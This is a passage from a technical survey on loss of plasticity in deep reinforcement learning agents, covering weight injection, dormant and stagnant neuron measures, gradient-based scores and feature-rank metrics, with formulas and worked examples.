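The researchers judged from the learning curves that injection consistently improved scores in 12 of the 57 games, improved them slightly in 18 and made no noticeable difference in 24. It lowered scores in Demon Attack and, slightly, in Assault and Robotank. Serious plasticity loss, at least of the kind that new final layers can fix, therefore seems to affect a minority of games for this agent.

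The percentage gains for individual games are probably too high, because they come from the best of the three injection times. If injection had no effect and the average score varied by 10% from one set of runs to another, the best of three sets would still look about 8% better than normal.

### What an improvement shows

Nikishin and colleagues call lost plasticity their "best interpretation" of the gains, and they tested several others, including that the gains come from the optimizer, since the new head starts with empty running averages. Copying the old head's averages to the new one made little difference, as did clearing the averages without adding weights. Resetting only the optimizer also did not improve the networks' probe scores in the image-labelling tasks.

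The injection's benefit cannot come mainly from protecting what the agent already knows from being overwritten, because versions that left the old head trainable generally did no worse than those that froze it.

Exploration is harder to exclude as an explanation. The injected agent behaves exactly like the original only until its first update. DQN takes the action with the highest estimated value, so if two actions are estimated at 5.00 and 5.01, a change of 0.02 in one estimate can change which action it takes. A fresh head may change its estimates faster, which would lead the agent to try more varied actions and perhaps find rewards that the original missed. In that case, the original network might have learned just as well from the same experience.

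The result on Assault is some evidence against the exploration explanation, because that agent mainly needed to try two neglected actions and the injection did not make it do so. A stronger test would train the original and injected networks on the same data, collected only by the original. If the injected network fitted the data faster, exploration could not be the reason.

The injection may also help because it lets the network represent functions that a single head could not. The number of trainable weights is unchanged, but the old head keeps supplying its predictions, so the new head can use all its weights for corrections. This explanation fits the paper's findings that smaller networks gained more from injection and that a network that was larger from the start scored about as well as the injected one.

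Both results also fit plasticity loss, if larger networks keep their plasticity for longer. The gains also grew with the learning rate and the replay ratio, neither of which changes what a network can represent. This favours plasticity loss as the main explanation, but it does not show how much of the gain in a given game comes from extra capacity. Training a fresh network of the original size on the agent's late experience would help to determine that.

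### Finding the part of the agent that is affected

Injection can also show which part of an agent has lost plasticity. Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, studied DrQ-v2, an agent that learns to control simulated robots from images. It normally uses data augmentation, which makes small random changes to the images during training. The agent learned far less without augmentation. Periodic resets consistently helped in that case, but with augmentation they helped little and sometimes did harm.

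The researchers then injected fresh weights into either the actor or the critic. In a walking robot that had trained with augmentation from the start, neither injection changed the result. In other agents, which had trained without augmentation for the first million steps and with it afterwards, adding fresh weights to the critic raised performance significantly. Turning on augmentation that late had not revived an agent by itself, so the critic's weights seem to have prevented recovery. Tests on two more robots supported this.

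Ma and colleagues conclude that the critic's loss of plasticity is the main reason such agents learn slowly. The PPO results point to the actor instead. The two findings are compatible, since which network loses more plasticity probably depends on the algorithm. DrQ-v2's critic learns from bootstrapped targets and also trains the encoder, while PPO updates its actor many times on each batch before discarding the batch.

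### When injection makes no difference

If an injection doesn't help, the network may still have lost plasticity. The agent may lack the experience it needs, as in Assault, or it may already be close to the highest possible score.

The damage may also lie in the encoder, which the standard injection does not refresh. At the moment of injection, the gradients from the two new heads cancel in the encoder. Its total gradient is therefore unchanged, and injection does not immediately help encoder neurons that have stopped responding. Injecting the whole network would address this, but the new encoder has to learn its features from scratch, and this version performed worst in the Atari tests.

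Montezuma's Revenge may be an example. Injection had no noticeable effect there, and double DQN normally earns no reward in the game. In 2022, however, Lyle and colleagues got a double DQN agent to score by adding extra outputs to the network and a penalty that trained them to match scaled-up versions of their initial values. The penalty affects every layer and may have kept the early layers able to learn, but it may also have changed how the agent explored.

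Injection is least suitable when the value estimates have diverged. If the old head predicts 10,000 for a state whose true value is 50, that frozen prediction stays in the sum and the new head has to learn a correction of −9,950. The SAC critics that diverged on the noisy quadruped task would face this problem. A full reset removes the inflated estimates along with everything else, so it is the better test for such an agent, despite the disruption it causes.

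## Dormant, dead and saturated neurons

A probe task takes thousands of extra updates at every checkpoint, so researchers also measure signs of plasticity loss directly in the running network. The most common sign is the share of neurons that produce little or no output. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero for every input adds nothing to the predictions and receives no gradient, so it can recover only if its inputs change enough to make its weighted sum positive again.

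### The dormancy score

Sokar and colleagues introduced the term "dormant neuron" in 2023. They give each neuron a score, which is its average activation divided by the average for its layer:

$$s_i^\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,|h_i^\ell(x)|}{\frac{1}{H^\ell}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,|h_k^\ell(x)|}$$

Here $h_i^\ell(x)$ is the output of neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$ for input $x$, $D$ is a sample of inputs such as states from the replay buffer, and $H^\ell$ is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron is dormant at threshold $\tau$ if its score is $\tau$ or less. The dormant ratio is the fraction of neurons outside the final layer that are dormant.

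The paper's text says that the scores in a layer sum to 1, but its formula makes them average 1. The formula is surely the intended version. If the scores summed to 1, at least 503 of the neurons in a layer of 512 would count as dormant at a threshold of 0.1, even in a healthy network.

Suppose a layer has four neurons with average activations of 2.0, 1.5, 0.49 and 0.01. Their mean is 1.0, so the scores equal the activations, and only the last neuron is dormant at a threshold of 0.1. If the first activation rises to 20, the mean becomes 5.5 and the third neuron's score falls from 0.49 to 0.089. The third neuron now counts as dormant too, and the dormant ratio rises from 25% to 50%, although that neuron's output has not changed.

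The score can also miss a real decline, because it stays the same for each neuron if all four activations shrink to a thousandth of their size. Neither problem arises at a threshold of zero, where a neuron counts as dormant only if it outputs zero for every sampled input. Sokar and colleagues used a threshold of zero to study how dormancy develops, and usually 0.1 to choose which neurons to reset.

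Even at a threshold of zero, the count of dormant neurons depends on the sample. A neuron that responds to one state in 200 has about a 73% chance of staying silent throughout a sample of 64 states, the size used for the Atari agents. In practice, the sample size seems to matter little, since samples of 32, 64, 256 and 1,024 states gave about the same percentage of dormant neurons at a threshold of 0.1.

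### Dead, saturated and linearized units

A neuron can stop being useful even when its output isn't low. Klein and colleagues distinguish dormant units, which have low activations, from saturated units, whose pre-activations have shifted so far that the nonlinearity no longer works as intended. A dead ReLU unit is both dormant and saturated.

| Unit | Output | Gradient to its incoming weights | Dormancy score |
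|---|---|---|---|
| Dead ReLU | Zero for every input | None | 0 |
| Dormant but not dead ReLU | Small on average | Only for inputs that activate it | Above 0, up to the threshold |
| Saturated tanh | Near 1 or −1 for every input | Almost none | Usually high |
| Linearized ReLU | Positive for every input | Passes through in full | Usually high |

The tanh function squeezes any sum into the range from −1 to 1. A tanh unit whose sums lie between 3 and 5 outputs between 0.995 and 0.9999, so very different inputs look almost the same to the next layer. The slope of the function is about 0.01 at a sum of 3 and 0.0002 at 5, so hardly any gradient gets through. The dormant ratio does not count such a unit as dormant because its output is large. Klein and colleagues report that Bjorck and colleagues studied the image-based agent DrQ-v2 and found saturated tanh policies in most of the runs they examined.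 Such policies push the robot's actions to their limits, and the failing runs stayed saturated.

A linearized ReLU unit has a positive weighted sum for every input, so the ReLU outputs that sum unchanged. The unit learns normally but adds no nonlinearity. If every unit in a network were linearized, the whole network would be a linear function of its input, however many layers it had.

Linearized and dead units can have the same cause. Klein and colleagues report that Lyle and colleagues, in later work, found that a network first has to unlearn its old outputs when its task changes. While it does so, the gradients may push a unit's sum in the same direction for all inputs. The unit is linearized if the sums all become positive and dead if they all become negative.

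### The fraction of active units

Ma and colleagues used a simpler count, the fraction of active units:

$$\Phi_{\mathcal{M}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n\in\mathcal{M}}\mathbf{1}\big(a_n(x)>0\big)$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is a part of the agent, such as the actor or the critic, $N$ is its number of neurons, and $a_n(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$. $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Averaging over many inputs measures the network's general behaviour.

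A layer can have a low active fraction without any dead neurons. If every neuron responds to a different 30% of the inputs, the active fraction is 0.3 and the dormant ratio at a threshold of zero is 0%. If 30% of the neurons respond to every input and the rest are dead, the active fraction is still 0.3, but the dormant ratio is 70%. A newly initialized ReLU network whose pre-activations are evenly spread around zero has an active fraction of about 0.5, so 0.5 is a better reference point than 1.

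Ma and colleagues compared DrQ-v2 with and without data augmentation. Augmentation increased the agent's returns and raised the critic's active fraction almost to the level of a fresh network. The active fractions of the actor and the encoder changed similarly with and without augmentation. These results, like their later injections of fresh weights, suggested that the critic was the part that limited learning. The *Plasticine* framework records both the active fraction and the dormant ratio during training, since researchers have not agreed on how to measure plasticity accurately.

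### How dormant neurons accumulate

Sokar and colleagues tracked DQN agents on the Atari games Demon Attack and Asterix, with five runs each. The agents began with few dormant neurons, and the percentage rose steadily during training. The researchers saw the same rise in other Atari games and in the actor and critic of SAC agents on MuJoCo tasks.

"The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning" tests whether dormant neurons become active again by comparing the set of neurons dormant at each point in training with the set that had been dormant earlier. The overlap coefficient of the two sets is the number of neurons in both divided by the size of the smaller set. If ten neurons were dormant before, 40 are dormant now, and nine belong to both sets, the coefficient is 0.9. The measured coefficient rose during training, which suggests that most dormant neurons stay dormant.

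The researchers also removed every neuron that became dormant, and the agents performed just as well without them. If these neurons had later become useful again, removing them should have lowered performance. However, the result does not show that dormancy is harmless, because the neurons were also dormant in the comparison agents. An agent that could still use them might have done better than both groups.

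Raising DQN's replay ratio from 0.25 to 2 increased the number of dormant neurons and lowered scores. At the higher ratio, an agent makes eight times as many updates in the same number of frames, so part of the increase in dormant neurons may simply reflect more training. At a replay ratio of 1, dividing the learning rate by four reduced the number of dormant neurons and improved scores, but the number was still high.

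### Changing targets or changing inputs

Sokar and colleagues attribute neuron dormancy to changing targets. They trained a small image classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs for 100 passes. The number of dormant neurons fell when the labels stayed fixed, but rose when they shuffled the labels every 20 passes, with a sharp jump at each shuffle. The photographs never changed, so changing targets alone can make neurons dormant.

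Their experiment with recorded game data suggested the same thing, because the number of dormant neurons fell only when the targets were fixed. But those targets were random, so they also removed bootstrapping and may have had a different scale from the agent's own value estimates. Neither experiment combined changing inputs with fixed targets. The results show that neurons can become dormant even when the inputs don't change, but they don't show that changing inputs are harmless.

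Elsayed and Mahmood tested that missing case in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* and came to nearly the opposite view. They associate changing inputs with plasticity loss and changing labels mainly with forgetting, because new labels should require changes only to the final layer.

In their test of changing inputs, a network learned to recognize handwritten digits from a million examples, shown one at a time, with the pixels rearranged every 5,000 examples. A network trained with Adam learned later arrangements more slowly and fell behind one that started from scratch on each arrangement. The share of zero activations (one minus the active fraction) rose substantially under all but three of the training methods they compared, so changing inputs can silence neurons too.

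Elsayed and Mahmood's tests of changing labels gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, most methods lost no plasticity when the labels changed every 2,500 examples. On EMNIST, which has 47 classes of handwritten letters and digits, most methods did lose plasticity, although changing the final layer should have been enough to fit the new labels there too. Elsayed and Mahmood had expected this because a class keeps its old label by chance about once in 47 switches instead of once in ten, so more labels change at each switch. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also means that changing targets can cause plasticity loss if the change is large enough.

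The argument about the final layer is also weaker for agents than for classifiers. Swapping labels keeps pictures of the same class together, so features that separate the classes remain useful. But an agent's targets can change in ways its features do not support. For example, two rooms in a game may look alike and be worth nothing to the agent until it finds treasure in one of them. The network then has to separate states it previously had no reason to distinguish.

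Changes in inputs and changes in targets both seem able to produce inactive neurons. How much each contributes in an agent is still unclear, because the two normally happen together.

### Testing whether dormancy does harm

Sokar and colleagues tested a network with many dormant neurons on a task it should have been able to learn. They trained a DQN agent on Demon Attack for 40 million frames at a replay ratio of 1, then trained its network and a fresh one to reproduce the outputs of a better DQN agent. The fresh network improved throughout, while the old one got steadily worse and even more of its neurons became dormant.

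This is strong evidence of plasticity loss, because both networks learned from the same data and the targets came from a real agent. It does not show that the dormant neurons were responsible, because the weights of the old network's active neurons also differed from fresh weights and may have been much larger.

Recycling the dormant neurons tests the cause more directly. This method, called ReDo, periodically gives each dormant neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. At a threshold of zero, this leaves the network's predictions for the sampled states unchanged, because the neuron contributed nothing before and its outgoing weights are zero immediately afterwards. But the neuron now responds to some inputs, so its outgoing weights receive a gradient and it can start to learn.

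Across 17 Atari games, DQN's performance collapsed as the replay ratio rose. Recycling dormant neurons prevented the collapse and let the agents benefit from the extra updates, although it brought no such gain to SAC agents of the usual size on MuJoCo tasks. Recycling the same number of randomly chosen neurons, or of the most active ones, made performance collapse, so the choice of neurons matters.

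Replacing working neurons destroys useful features, so that check should show harm whether or not dormant neurons are a problem. Recycling dormant neurons may help either because it removes a fault or simply because it supplies fresh weights without destroying anything. Adding the same number of fresh neurons while leaving the dormant ones in place would help to separate these explanations.

In the closest available experiment, networks with layers two or four times wider from the start performed only slightly better than the standard network, and about the same percentage of their neurons became dormant. Extra neurons at the start are therefore a poor substitute for fresh ones later, but this result does not show whether the dormant neurons themselves need to be removed.

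### The layer after the encoder

A single figure for the whole network does not show which layers contain the dormant neurons. Sokar and Castro (2025) examined Rainbow agents with all layers four times their usual width in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The encoder, made up of image-filter layers, had few dormant neurons. Most were in the first dense layer after it, where every neuron receives every encoder output. *Impoola* (2025) describes the same pattern in PPO agents on Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels.

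Sokar and Castro then replaced each of the encoder's output feature maps with its average value. In a standard DQN, this would cut the inputs to each neuron in the next layer from 3,136 to 64. Agents with this change had fewer dormant neurons and scored higher. This suggests that the connection between the encoder and the dense layer is part of the problem, but it does not explain why the neurons become dormant.

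Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, proposed a cause. Norton trained PPO agents whose encoders kept their random starting weights, so the inputs to the next layer did not depend on training of the encoder. The explanation rests on a ratio called the offset:

$$\text{offset}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average encoder output over a set of screens, and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances of those outputs. The offset is large when the outputs form a tight cluster far from zero. Pong, which has a bright, mostly unchanging screen, has a typical offset of 27.5, compared with 2.9 for Breakout and 1.3 for Space Invaders.

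A ReLU neuron is active on one side of a boundary in its input space and outputs zero on the other. When an agent's screens form a small, distant cluster in that space, a boundary set by random weights will probably miss the cluster. The neuron is then either active for every screen (linearized) or inactive for every screen (dead).

To test this in Pong, Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen before the encoder received it. This increased the number of live neurons at the end of training from 3 to 6 out of 64 to 59 to 63. Norton also tried adding a fixed set of numbers to the encoder's outputs without changing the screens. Agents ended training with 56 to 63 live neurons when the added numbers lowered the offset, and with 2 or 3 when they raised it. But these changes also altered the overall size of the layer's inputs, so the offset may not be the only cause.

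In those figures, a neuron counts as alive if it is active on at least 1% of the test screens. Under a second rule, which requires an average output above 0.01, the agents whose input had the average screen subtracted had only 38 to 53 live neurons. Counts from different studies are hard to compare unless the studies use the same rule and similar screens.

Norton's second proposed cause is the size of the training steps. Adam can change every weight by about the learning rate in one step. If these changes all push a neuron's sum in the same direction, they add up. With inputs of size 1 and Norton's learning rate of 0.00025, one step could move the sum by about 0.78 in a neuron with 3,136 inputs, but by 0.016 in one with 64. This is consistent with Sokar and Castro's experiments, in which averaging helped.

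The evidence for this second cause is weaker. In Breakout agents, the layer with 3,136 inputs per neuron typically lost 75% of its neurons, and the next layer, with 64 inputs per neuron, lost 27%. The layer with more inputs per neuron was expected to lose more, but the order reversed under some stricter rules for counting lost neurons.

These results make dead neurons a less certain sign of plasticity loss. A large offset can kill neurons even in an untrained network, so a fresh network facing the same screens would also lose many. By the usual definition, the older network has lost plasticity only if it learns worse than the fresh one. Breakout scores also did not clearly improve with more live neurons.

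Frozen encoders are also an unusual case. When the encoder was trained, its offset fell early in training, and 53 of the 64 neurons in the next layer typically stayed alive. The offset may therefore explain less of the dormancy in ordinary agents.

### Measuring gradients instead of activations

The main objection to all these counts is that a neuron's activation describes its present output, not its ability to change. Leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative sums by a small number, often 0.01, instead of setting them to zero, so some gradient always gets through. When Sokar and colleagues replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, only slightly fewer neurons became dormant, which they took as a sign that ReLU was not the main cause.

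The score itself may partly explain that result. A leaky ReLU neuron with a sum of −5 outputs −0.05. If the average activation in its layer is 1, its score is 0.05 and it counts as dormant at a threshold of 0.1, even though it can still learn.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, keep the form of the dormancy score but use the size of each neuron's gradient. They call the measure GraMa:

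$$G_i^\ell=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\lVert\nabla_{h_i^\ell}L(x)\rVert}{\frac{1}{H^\ell}\sum_k\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\lVert\nabla_{h_k^\ell}L(x)\rVert}$$

$L$ is the training loss. A neuron counts as inactive if its score is at or below a threshold, which was 0.01 in the main experiments. Training already computes gradients, so the measure adds little overhead.

The printed GraMa formula uses the gradient with respect to the neuron's output, which can be large even for a dead neuron. If raising a dead neuron's output would reduce the loss, the gradient at its output is nonzero, but the ReLU's zero slope blocks it from reaching the incoming weights. The paper's proof that neurons with a dormancy score of zero also have a GraMa score of zero instead uses the gradient after it has passed back through the ReLU. That version fits the measure's purpose, since only the gradient that gets through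 can change the neuron's incoming weights.

In plain ReLU networks, the two measures largely agree. Liu, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier on a growing set of classes from CIFAR-100, a data set with 100 kinds of object. The classifier's accuracy declined as more neurons became inactive by the gradient measure. Resetting neurons improved accuracy by a similar amount whichever measure was used to choose them.

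Researchers expected the measures to differ in newer designs such as BRO-net, an agent network with skip connections and layer normalization. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so an activation recorded after the addition combines several contributions. Layer normalization rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, which can hide an unusually weak or strong neuron.

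The researchers sorted BRO-net's neurons by activation and by gradient on a DeepMind Control Suite task in which a simulated dog has to walk. Activation-based recycling missed many neurons with weak gradients and reset others with strong ones. The two measures therefore disagree, but the comparison can't show which is right because it assumes that a neuron with a strong gradient can learn.

The effects on performance are better evidence. On four dog and humanoid tasks, with four runs each, resetting neurons chosen by the gradient measure gave higher returns than resetting those chosen by activation or resetting none. In the dog-walking task, removing neurons with weak gradients also did less harm than removing those with low activations. The weak gradients persisted too. Of 1,000 neurons that were inactive early in training, none later rose above the threshold.

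The gradient measure also worked better in versions of SAC with ReLU replaced by tanh or the sigmoid, a similar function with outputs between 0 and 1. When the task was to move a four-legged ant, activation-based resets sometimes made the agent perform worse than no resets. Gradient-based resets helped, although with tanh the share of inactive neurons still rose during training.

A weak gradient is an imperfect sign that a neuron cannot learn. The gradient depends on the current targets, so it may be small because the neuron's output already suits them. The same neuron might change quickly with other targets. Under Adam, small but steady gradients can also move a weight about as fast as large ones.

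GraMa, a gradient-based score, can wrongly mark a neuron as inactive just after it has been reset. The reset sets the neuron's outgoing weights to zero, so its output does not affect the loss, no gradient reaches its incoming weights, and GraMa gives it a score of zero. But the outgoing weights can change at the next update, and the incoming weights can then start to learn. The dormancy score would correctly treat this neuron as active.

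### Stagnant neurons

A gradient of a given size matters less to a neuron whose weights are large. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, therefore divide the gradient by the size of the incoming weights. For neuron $i$, let $g_i(t)$ be the gradient for those weights at update $t$ and $w_i(t)$ the weights themselves. The average over $T$ updates is

$$u_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\lVert g_i(t)\rVert}{\lVert w_i(t)\rVert+\epsilon}$$

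where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron is stagnant if $u_i$ is less than 0.25 times the average for its layer. Neurons far above the average are called volatile.

The table uses invented figures to show how the three measures can select different neurons in the same layer. In this example, both gradient-based measures use the gradient for the incoming weights. The thresholds are 0.1 for dormancy, 0.01 for GraMa and 0.25 for stagnation, and scores at or below the threshold are in bold.

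| Neuron | Mean activation | Gradient | Weight size | Dormancy score | GraMa score | Stagnation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.50 | 0.400 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.800 | 2 | **0.05** | 2.00 | 2.61 |
| C | 1.45 | 0.004 | 2 | 1.45 | **0.01** | **0.01** |
| D | 1.00 | 0.396 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.99 | **0.06** |

Neuron B is rarely active but receives a strong gradient when it is. Neuron D has nearly the same gradient as A, but its weights are 20 times as large, so a step of a given size changes them by a much smaller fraction.

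Liu, Gao and colleagues studied teams of agents in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions and a shared mixing network combines the estimates into a value for the whole team. When two teams of five units fought in the strategy game StarCraft II and the types of unit changed on a fixed schedule, win rates fell below those of agents that trained on one task throughout. In a simpler game, where two agents choose actions and receive a reward from a table, the network trained on four other tasks after the first, then learned the first task less accurately than it had the first time.

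Stagnant neurons accumulated mainly in the mixing network, even when the teams trained on a single task. They tended to remain stagnant from one measurement to the next. Their number changed over time in a different way from the numbers of dormant neurons and of neurons with low GraMa scores, and resets based on either of those measures did not fix the stagnation.

The researchers then deliberately made some neurons stagnant by altering their gradients but not their outputs. In the table game, the network's error grew with the number of neurons they altered, which shows that weakening neurons' updates can hinder learning. Neurons that become stagnant naturally may do less damage, since one that changes at a fifth of its layer's average rate still learns.

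Like the dormancy score, whether a neuron counts as stagnant depends on the other neurons in its layer. Suppose all ten neurons in a layer have a ratio of 0.1, and one rises to 10. The average becomes 1.09, and the other nine become stagnant even though their ratios haven't changed. Liu, Gao and colleagues found that stagnant neurons became more common as the number of volatile neurons increased, but the formula could produce that result even if none of the stagnant neurons had changed.

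## Representation collapse and the rank of the features

Representation collapse is the shrinking of a layer's features into very few independent directions, so that different states give the final layer similar inputs. Counts of dormant or stagnant neurons can miss it, because every neuron can be active and receive a strong gradient even when the neurons are redundant. If 512 neurons all respond to every state in the same way, for example, the final layer gets only one useful number per state. Researchers therefore also estimate the rank of the features, which is the number of independent directions they use.

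### Two states with nearly the same features

Suppose a network has two features, and their values are (1, 2) for both state A and state B. The final layer then computes $w_1+2w_2$ for both states, so it predicts the same value for them whatever the weights are. If A's true value is 0 and B's is 10, the best the final layer can do is predict 5 for both.

Now let B's features be (1, 2.01). With $w_1=-2000$ and $w_2=1000$, the final layer outputs exactly 0 for A and 10 for B, so the network can represent the right answer, but learning it is much harder. A gradient step on A that raises A's value by 1 also raises B's by 1.004, because their features point in almost the same direction. If plain gradient descent trains only the final layer, an error in the difference between the two values shrinks about a million times more slowly than an error in their average. A fresh network that gave the two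 states clearly different features would learn the difference much faster.

The same limit applies to thousands of states. If their features span $r$ directions, the final layer can set the values of only $r$ states independently for each action, and those determine the values of the remaining states.

Training the earlier layers can sometimes fix this. When the network predicts 5 for both states, the errors have opposite signs, so the gradients push the features of A and B apart. But if the two states already have similar activations one layer earlier, their gradients for the weights between the two layers nearly cancel. Low rank in the last hidden layer therefore slows learning but does not always prevent it.

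### Five measures of rank

To measure rank, researchers put the features of $n$ sampled states into a matrix $\Phi$, with one row per state and one column per neuron. Dividing $\Phi$ by $\sqrt n$ makes samples of different sizes comparable. A singular value decomposition then splits the scaled matrix into independent directions and gives each a singular value $\sigma_i$, which measures how far the features extend in that direction. For example, a scaled matrix might have singular values 10, 5, 1 and 0.1.

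Kumar and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on implicit under-parameterization, used a measure called srank. It is the smallest number of directions whose singular values make up a share $1-\delta$ of the total:

$$\text{srank}_\delta=\min\Big\{k:\frac{\sum_{i=1}^k\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^d\sigma_i}\ge 1-\delta\Big\}$$

They set $\delta$ to 0.01. The example values add up to 16.1. The first two make up 93.2% of that and the first three 99.4%, so the srank is 3.

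The feature rank, which Lyle and colleagues introduced in 2022, counts the singular values above a fixed cutoff $\epsilon$:

$$\rho_\epsilon=\big|\{i:\sigma_i>\epsilon\}\big|$$

With the paper's cutoff of 0.01, all four directions count, so the feature rank is 4. The definition divides by $\sqrt n$, but the paper's appendix describes a procedure that uses 50,000 transitions and does not mention this division. Leaving it out would make the cutoff more than 200 times as lenient.

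Roy and Vetterli's entropy-based effective rank (2007) has no cutoff. It treats the singular values as shares, $p_i=\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, and measures how evenly they are spread:

$$\text{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

If four directions had equal singular values, the result would be 4. In the example the shares are 0.621, 0.311, 0.062 and 0.006, which gives about 2.37.

The stable rank compares the sum of the squared singular values with the largest square:

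$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Here that is $126.01/100$, or about 1.26.

Moalla and colleagues mainly used a fifth measure, related to principal component analysis (PCA). It has the same form as srank but uses squared singular values, so weak directions count for less. The first two squared values make up 99.2% of the total, so the PCA rank is 2.

The names of these rank measures are easy to confuse. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) uses "effective rank" for srank. Moalla and colleagues call the PCA rank "feature rank". *Vision Transformers That Never Stop Learning* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "srank" for the stable rank.

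The table shows all five measures for the example, for the same values divided by 2,000, and for a healthy layer. The healthy layer has 512 independent ReLU neurons whose weighted sums follow a standard normal distribution, and the sample of states is very large.

| Measure | 10, 5, 1, 0.1 | Divided by 2,000 | 512 independent ReLU neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| srank, $\delta=0.01$ | 3 | 3 | 507 |
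| Feature rank, cutoff 0.01 | 4 | 0 | 512 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 2.37 | 2.37 | 486 |
| Stable rank | 1.26 | 1.26 | 3.1 |
| PCA rank, $\delta=0.01$ | 2 | 2 | 505 |

The healthy layer has a stable rank of only 3.1 because ReLU outputs are never negative. Their shared positive average creates one very strong direction, and stable rank is measured relative to that direction. A stable rank of 3 is therefore not concerning in a ReLU network, although an srank of 3 out of 512 would be.

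Moalla and colleagues tracked five measures in their PPO agents, including all of these except the stable rank. The average correlation between two measures over a training run ranged from 0.51 to 0.99, depending on the pair. Most measures therefore show a large decline, but comparing absolute values across studies is not very informative. Rank also depends on the network's design and on how varied the states are, so the rank of a newly initialized network on the same states is a better reference point.

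### Features that shrink towards zero

Dividing the singular values by 2,000 changes only the feature rank, because the other four measures depend on ratios between singular values, which don't change with the overall size of the features. Those four are always at least 1, except when the features are all exactly zero and the ratios are undefined.

Lyle and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which many output heads learn to predict future rewards from the same features. If the agent finds no rewards, all the features decay towards zero. The part that is the same in every state decays slowest, at a rate of $1-\gamma$, so for a while it is almost all that remains.

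Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the features have two directions that both start with a singular value of 1. The shared direction decays at a rate of 0.01. The other direction distinguishes between states, and in this example it decays at a rate of 0.109. The srank drops from 2 to 1 after about 46 units of time and stays there. The feature rank drops to 1 after about 42 units and to 0 after about 461. Only the feature rank shows whether the network has one strong direction left or its features have almost vanished.

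The feature rank has the opposite weakness, because its fixed cutoff makes it depend on the scale of the features. If the features shrink by a factor of 2,000 and the final-layer weights grow by the same factor, the network's predictions don't change, but the feature rank in the example still falls from 4 to 0. The drop partly reflects a real change, since a final-layer step of a given size now changes the predictions 2,000 times less, although the earlier layers receive larger gradients. Growing features can also hide a collapse. With singular values of 10 and 0.001, the feature rank is 1. Multiplying both by 100 raises it to 2, although the second direction is still 10,000 times weaker than the first. Reporting one relative measure and one absolute measure guards against both errors.

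### Bootstrapping and falling rank

Most of the early evidence for rank collapse came from offline agents, which learn only from recorded experience. Kumar and colleagues trained DQN on recordings of Atari games and SAC on recordings of simulated robots, and measured srank on samples of 2,048 transitions. After an initial learning period, srank fell, and in Atari it often ended between 20 and 100 in a layer of 512 neurons. Performance generally fell too, and the decline in rank tended to begin near the agent's peak score. The rank still fell when the agents had four times as much recorded data.

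Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in online DQN and Rainbow agents, which collect their own experience. When they raised the replay ratio, so that the agents made more updates per step, srank fell earlier and scores were lower. The results for SAC were less consistent. More updates lowered both srank and returns on the four-legged ant, but on three simpler robots srank rose and the agents did well.

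In a small gridworld, where the optimal values can be calculated exactly, the researchers tested whether the features could still represent those values by fitting a new final layer to them at different points in training. The fitting error grew as the srank fell, and by the end the features could not represent the optimal values at all. This is more direct evidence of harm than a falling score, because the fit involves no exploration.

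Several control experiments pointed to bootstrapping as the cause. The srank still fell when the agent evaluated one fixed policy, so a changing policy was not necessary for the decline. It did not fall when the network trained on returns summed from the recorded data instead of bootstrapped targets. It also fell little when the gridworld network trained on the exact values of its current policy, even though that policy kept changing.

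In another control, Kumar and colleagues gave the gridworld network fresh random weights before every round of fitting, and the srank still collapsed. A network with fresh weights has lost no plasticity, so the low rank must have come through the targets, which the previous network had helped to produce. Rank collapse can therefore occur without plasticity loss, and replacing the weights may not fix it.

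The paper also offers a theory of how bootstrapping lowers rank. Gradient descent tends to strengthen the strong directions in a network faster than the weak ones. In ordinary supervised learning this happens once, but a bootstrapping agent fits its new estimates to targets made from its old ones, so the effect compounds. In one simplified model, the strength of a direction after many rounds is $1+s+s^2+\dots$, where $s$ is the fraction that is kept each round. Two directions with $s=0.9$ and $s=0.1$ start equal and approach strengths of 10 and 1.11, so the weaker one's share of the total falls from a half to a tenth.

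That calculation does not show that the fall in rank is harmful, because in the same model the rank also falls when each round fits its targets perfectly and the estimates converge to the true values. Some loss of rank is expected as the estimates become accurate, since long-term values depend mostly on features of the environment that persist from step to step. The paper's second model, a deep network without nonlinearities, better explains harmful collapse. In that model, gradient descent trades some accuracy in fitting the targets for lower rank, and the errors build up over the rounds.

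Kumar and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse with a penalty of $\sigma_{\max}^2-\sigma_{\min}^2$, which shrinks the largest singular value of the features and raises the smallest. On small offline data sets, it improved DQN in all 16 Atari games, with a median gain of 74.5%. For an offline method designed to avoid overestimating unfamiliar actions, it helped in 11 of the 16 games, with a median gain of 14.1%. Online, it raised Rainbow's median performance by about 20% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. The researchers concluded that the penalty treats a symptom rather than the root cause. Even the offline gains don't establish that low rank was the problem, because the penalty also limits the overall size of the features, which could stabilize training by itself.

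### Sparse rewards and the Rainbow agents

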